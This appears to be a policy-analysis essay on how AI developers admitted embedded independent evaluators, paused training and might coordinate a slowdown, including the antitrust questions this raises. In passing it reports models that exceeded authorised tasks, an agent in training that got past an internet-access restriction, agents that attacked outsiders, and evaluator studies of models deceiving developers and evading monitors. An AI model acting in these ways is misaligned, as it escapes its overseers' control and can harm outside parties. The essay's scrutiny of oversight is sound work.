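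Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day to match the commitment and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Google DeepMind also backed the call. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had said in January that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Agreeing with Amodei required little of Musk and Hassabis, and neither seems to have promised to admit evaluators.

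On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the Accord is voluntary and does not explain how the reviews should work. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

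### Bargaining over what evaluators could publish

Two people familiar with the negotiations over independent reviews said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters reporting carried by the Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it let evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

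The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. These fears are reasonable, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a new training method makes a model much better at programming and also more likely to hide its mistakes. An evaluator can hardly explain the danger without describing the method.

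On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI delivered

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

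OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 32 days after Anthropic. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for two of the four: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
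| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Subject** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| **Access** | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
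| **Publication** | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls its report but may publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories; METR may object in public | Confidential information, but not findings removed merely for being unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |
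| **Talking to employees** | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Only staff OpenAI has approved | Only researchers OpenAI has approved |

The Anthropic terms come mainly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For OpenAI, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's conditions.

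Apollo also may not publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo cannot find a record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it may not report what the engineer said.

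A bigger gap in Transluce's work is that it cannot publish results about internal models. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Transluce could not tell the public what it found in such a model, although its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and can take disputes to the same committee.

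OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It also intends to assess the monitors separately. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, but Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that the alignment assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

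Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, since the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some findings, and it reportedly turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. So it may be independent of OpenAI, but its job is different from an inspector's.

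### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

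OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. These are good reasons to start with a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and OpenAI did not provide it. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI did not have to admit them.

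Mother Jones goes further, objecting that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the evaluators see. The magazine has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of its criticism.

Anthropic's better terms apply only to METR. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish, so SecureBio has less freedom than Transluce has at OpenAI. Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty may find it hard to be strict with a developer that does so much business with its owner.

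METR takes no payment from developers, so it lacks the most obvious reason for leniency in auditors chosen by their clients. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that developers give it access and free use of their models. A developer that disliked METR could withdraw both, and METR's research would suffer.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that an evaluator with an employee's access also has as many documents to read as an employee. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. METR also lacks a bank regulator's power to punish the company it examines and can only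 publish what it finds.

A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much a developer can withhold even without a veto. Before the embedded team started work, METR had begun using internal data and interviews to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

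Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that releasing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That risk is a serious safety argument for the redactions, but they also suit Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. At least METR could tell readers that evidence was missing and publish a conclusion that contradicted Anthropic's own report.

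Google, Meta and xAI have promised outside reviews by signing the Accord, but none appears to have announced an embedded evaluator by the end of November. Google and Meta have worked with METR in other ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which each participating company let METR examine its most capable internal models, then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

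### Pauses, a shelved model and a delayed training run

OpenAI and Anthropic had already interrupted some work before Amodei's essay. In August OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

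OpenAI stopped training again in September, after an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access. It said it would also pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

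The decision probably cost OpenAI some sales, but the company still had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing on 3 September. Business customers would also notice and dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have shelved the model because it was a defective product.

Anthropic's largest delay became public on 30 November, when Amodei said the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if it is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another during further testing.

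Anthropic is using the delay to move staff into safety and security. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* says the company has reassigned dozens of technical employees, is moving over 100 more, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. When a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop the next one.

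METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would be set back as much as by a stop of about 11 weeks at the earlier pace. The actual loss should be smaller, because smaller research projects are continuing and Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October.

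The leading developers also kept announcing models after Amodei's call to slow down. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after his essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, on 30 September. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it disclosed the training delay. Postponing a training run mostly affects products that customers would not have seen for months, so a developer gives up less by doing that than by withholding a finished model.

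A training delay is also harder for rivals to verify, because they can see when a model goes on sale but not when its training starts. METR's team at Anthropic could check when training starts, which might make the delay more believable. But Anthropic can resume training whenever it chooses, and the models of the AI race suggest that rivals will respond more to a commitment that is hard to reverse.

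### What the order of events suggests

If rivalry over safety explains these changes, developers should have acted after a competitor did, and matched or exceeded its standard to avoid losing customers, staff or public trust. Altman's pledge fits this pattern well, because he made it on the day Amodei's essay came out and promised the same thing. Anthropic then carried out its promise first, and critics could compare OpenAI's terms with those METR had at Anthropic. This may yet push OpenAI to improve its terms.

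The access companies delivered fits a race to the top less well, because OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had already given METR, and Google, Meta and xAI seem to have offered no embedded access. There is also no evidence so far that Anthropic won business or staff by admitting METR. Less than seven weeks passed between that agreement and the end of November, which is a short time for such gains to appear, but without them rivals have little commercial reason to match Anthropic's more demanding terms.

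The July incidents better explain the first pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work in August, weeks before Amodei's essay, and both had just discovered that their models had attacked outsiders. Each could have made the decision without watching the other. OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident of its own. The developers may also have felt pressure to protect their shared reputation, since people who read about rogue agents might distrust all of them.

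The incidents do not fully explain the embedded evaluators. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, and could publish only a broad summary. OpenAI was trying the practice more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay. It had presumably arranged the pilot before it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which it did the day before the pilot began. Meta also had an incident but does not seem to have embedded evaluators. Amodei added a public promise of wider access and freedom to publish, which Altman then felt able, or obliged, to match.

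The companies signed the Accord 17 days after making their September pledges, so government pressure through the Accord cannot explain the pledges, though the companies may have hoped to influence or head off regulation. That pressure could explain why they followed through. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. ITPro takes the reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act.

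That reading is too strong. The Accord has no legal force, and three other signatories do not appear to have embedded evaluators two months after signing. California sued the same week as OpenAI's announcement, but Transluce had published its terms the previous Friday, so the lawsuit did not start the negotiations. OpenAI may still have been expecting legal trouble for months and wanted to show that it was taking precautions.

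Most plausibly, the incidents led both companies to stop some work and made the public want independent information. Amodei's pledge then set a standard that Altman publicly accepted, and the Accord made doing nothing more awkward. Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain. It followed no announced incident or legal deadline, and Anthropic's safety framework did not require it. The company had told investors on 10 November that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so concern about its own progress may have mattered more than anything a rival did.

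### Whether slowing together would be a cartel

The second step in Amodei's September essay is to coordinate the industry's pace. This raises the fear Max von Thun described, of a "safety cartel". The fear has a sound economic basis. Suppose three developers each spend $3 billion on a new model every six months, and each new model mostly wins back customers from the other two. If all three agree to skip one model, each saves $3 billion and loses few sales. Customers wait another six months for better models, and the developers profit even if the delay makes nobody safer.

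The same feature makes a joint delay attractive for safety. In the break-even condition, *f* is what a careful firm loses to a faster rival, and that loss disappears when all the firms wait. An agreement to slow down would therefore look much the same whether the developers wanted to prevent a disaster or save money.

American antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic could postpone its training, as long as each decided independently. Companies may also lobby together for stricter regulation, even if it would hurt smaller competitors. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the worst kinds.

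A safety motive is a weak legal defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court replied that the legality of an agreement depends on its effect on competition, and that an industry may not decide that competition itself is bad for the public. A group of AI developers that agreed to release no new models before July would face much the same objection.

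Joint safety research and common testing standards are easier to defend. A federal law on joint research and standard-setting requires courts to weigh the benefits of such work against the harm to competition, and reduces the damages participants can face if they notify the government. Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favourable answer would reassure them but would not stop customers or rivals from suing.

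The European Union allows some agreements that restrict competition if they bring enough benefit to consumers and go no further than necessary. But regulators should watch for agreements like the one Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler made not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for it. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies already knew how to make cleaner cars, and the agreement protected each of them from a rival that might do so.

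If AI developers agreed to run certain tests before training a more powerful model, they would set a minimum safety standard that any of them could exceed. This would be less like a cartel than agreeing on the date of the next release, which would limit how quickly each developer could improve even if it had dealt with the danger. Developers could still abuse an agreement on testing by choosing tests that only large companies can afford.

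Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a compulsory waiting period are not making a private agreement. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use new advanced models to help build more powerful ones, along with mandatory independent tests. He also wants regulators to be able to block training or release when the risks are unacceptable. Established developers could still gain if the rules kept newcomers out, so legislators would need to check that the tests measured danger and that smaller companies could take them.

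The slowdowns so far do not look like the work of a cartel. OpenAI and Anthropic announced them at different times and gave different reasons, and Anthropic and Google kept announcing new models. Anthropic also cut its Opus prices by 20% in September, which a member of a successful cartel would be unlikely to do.
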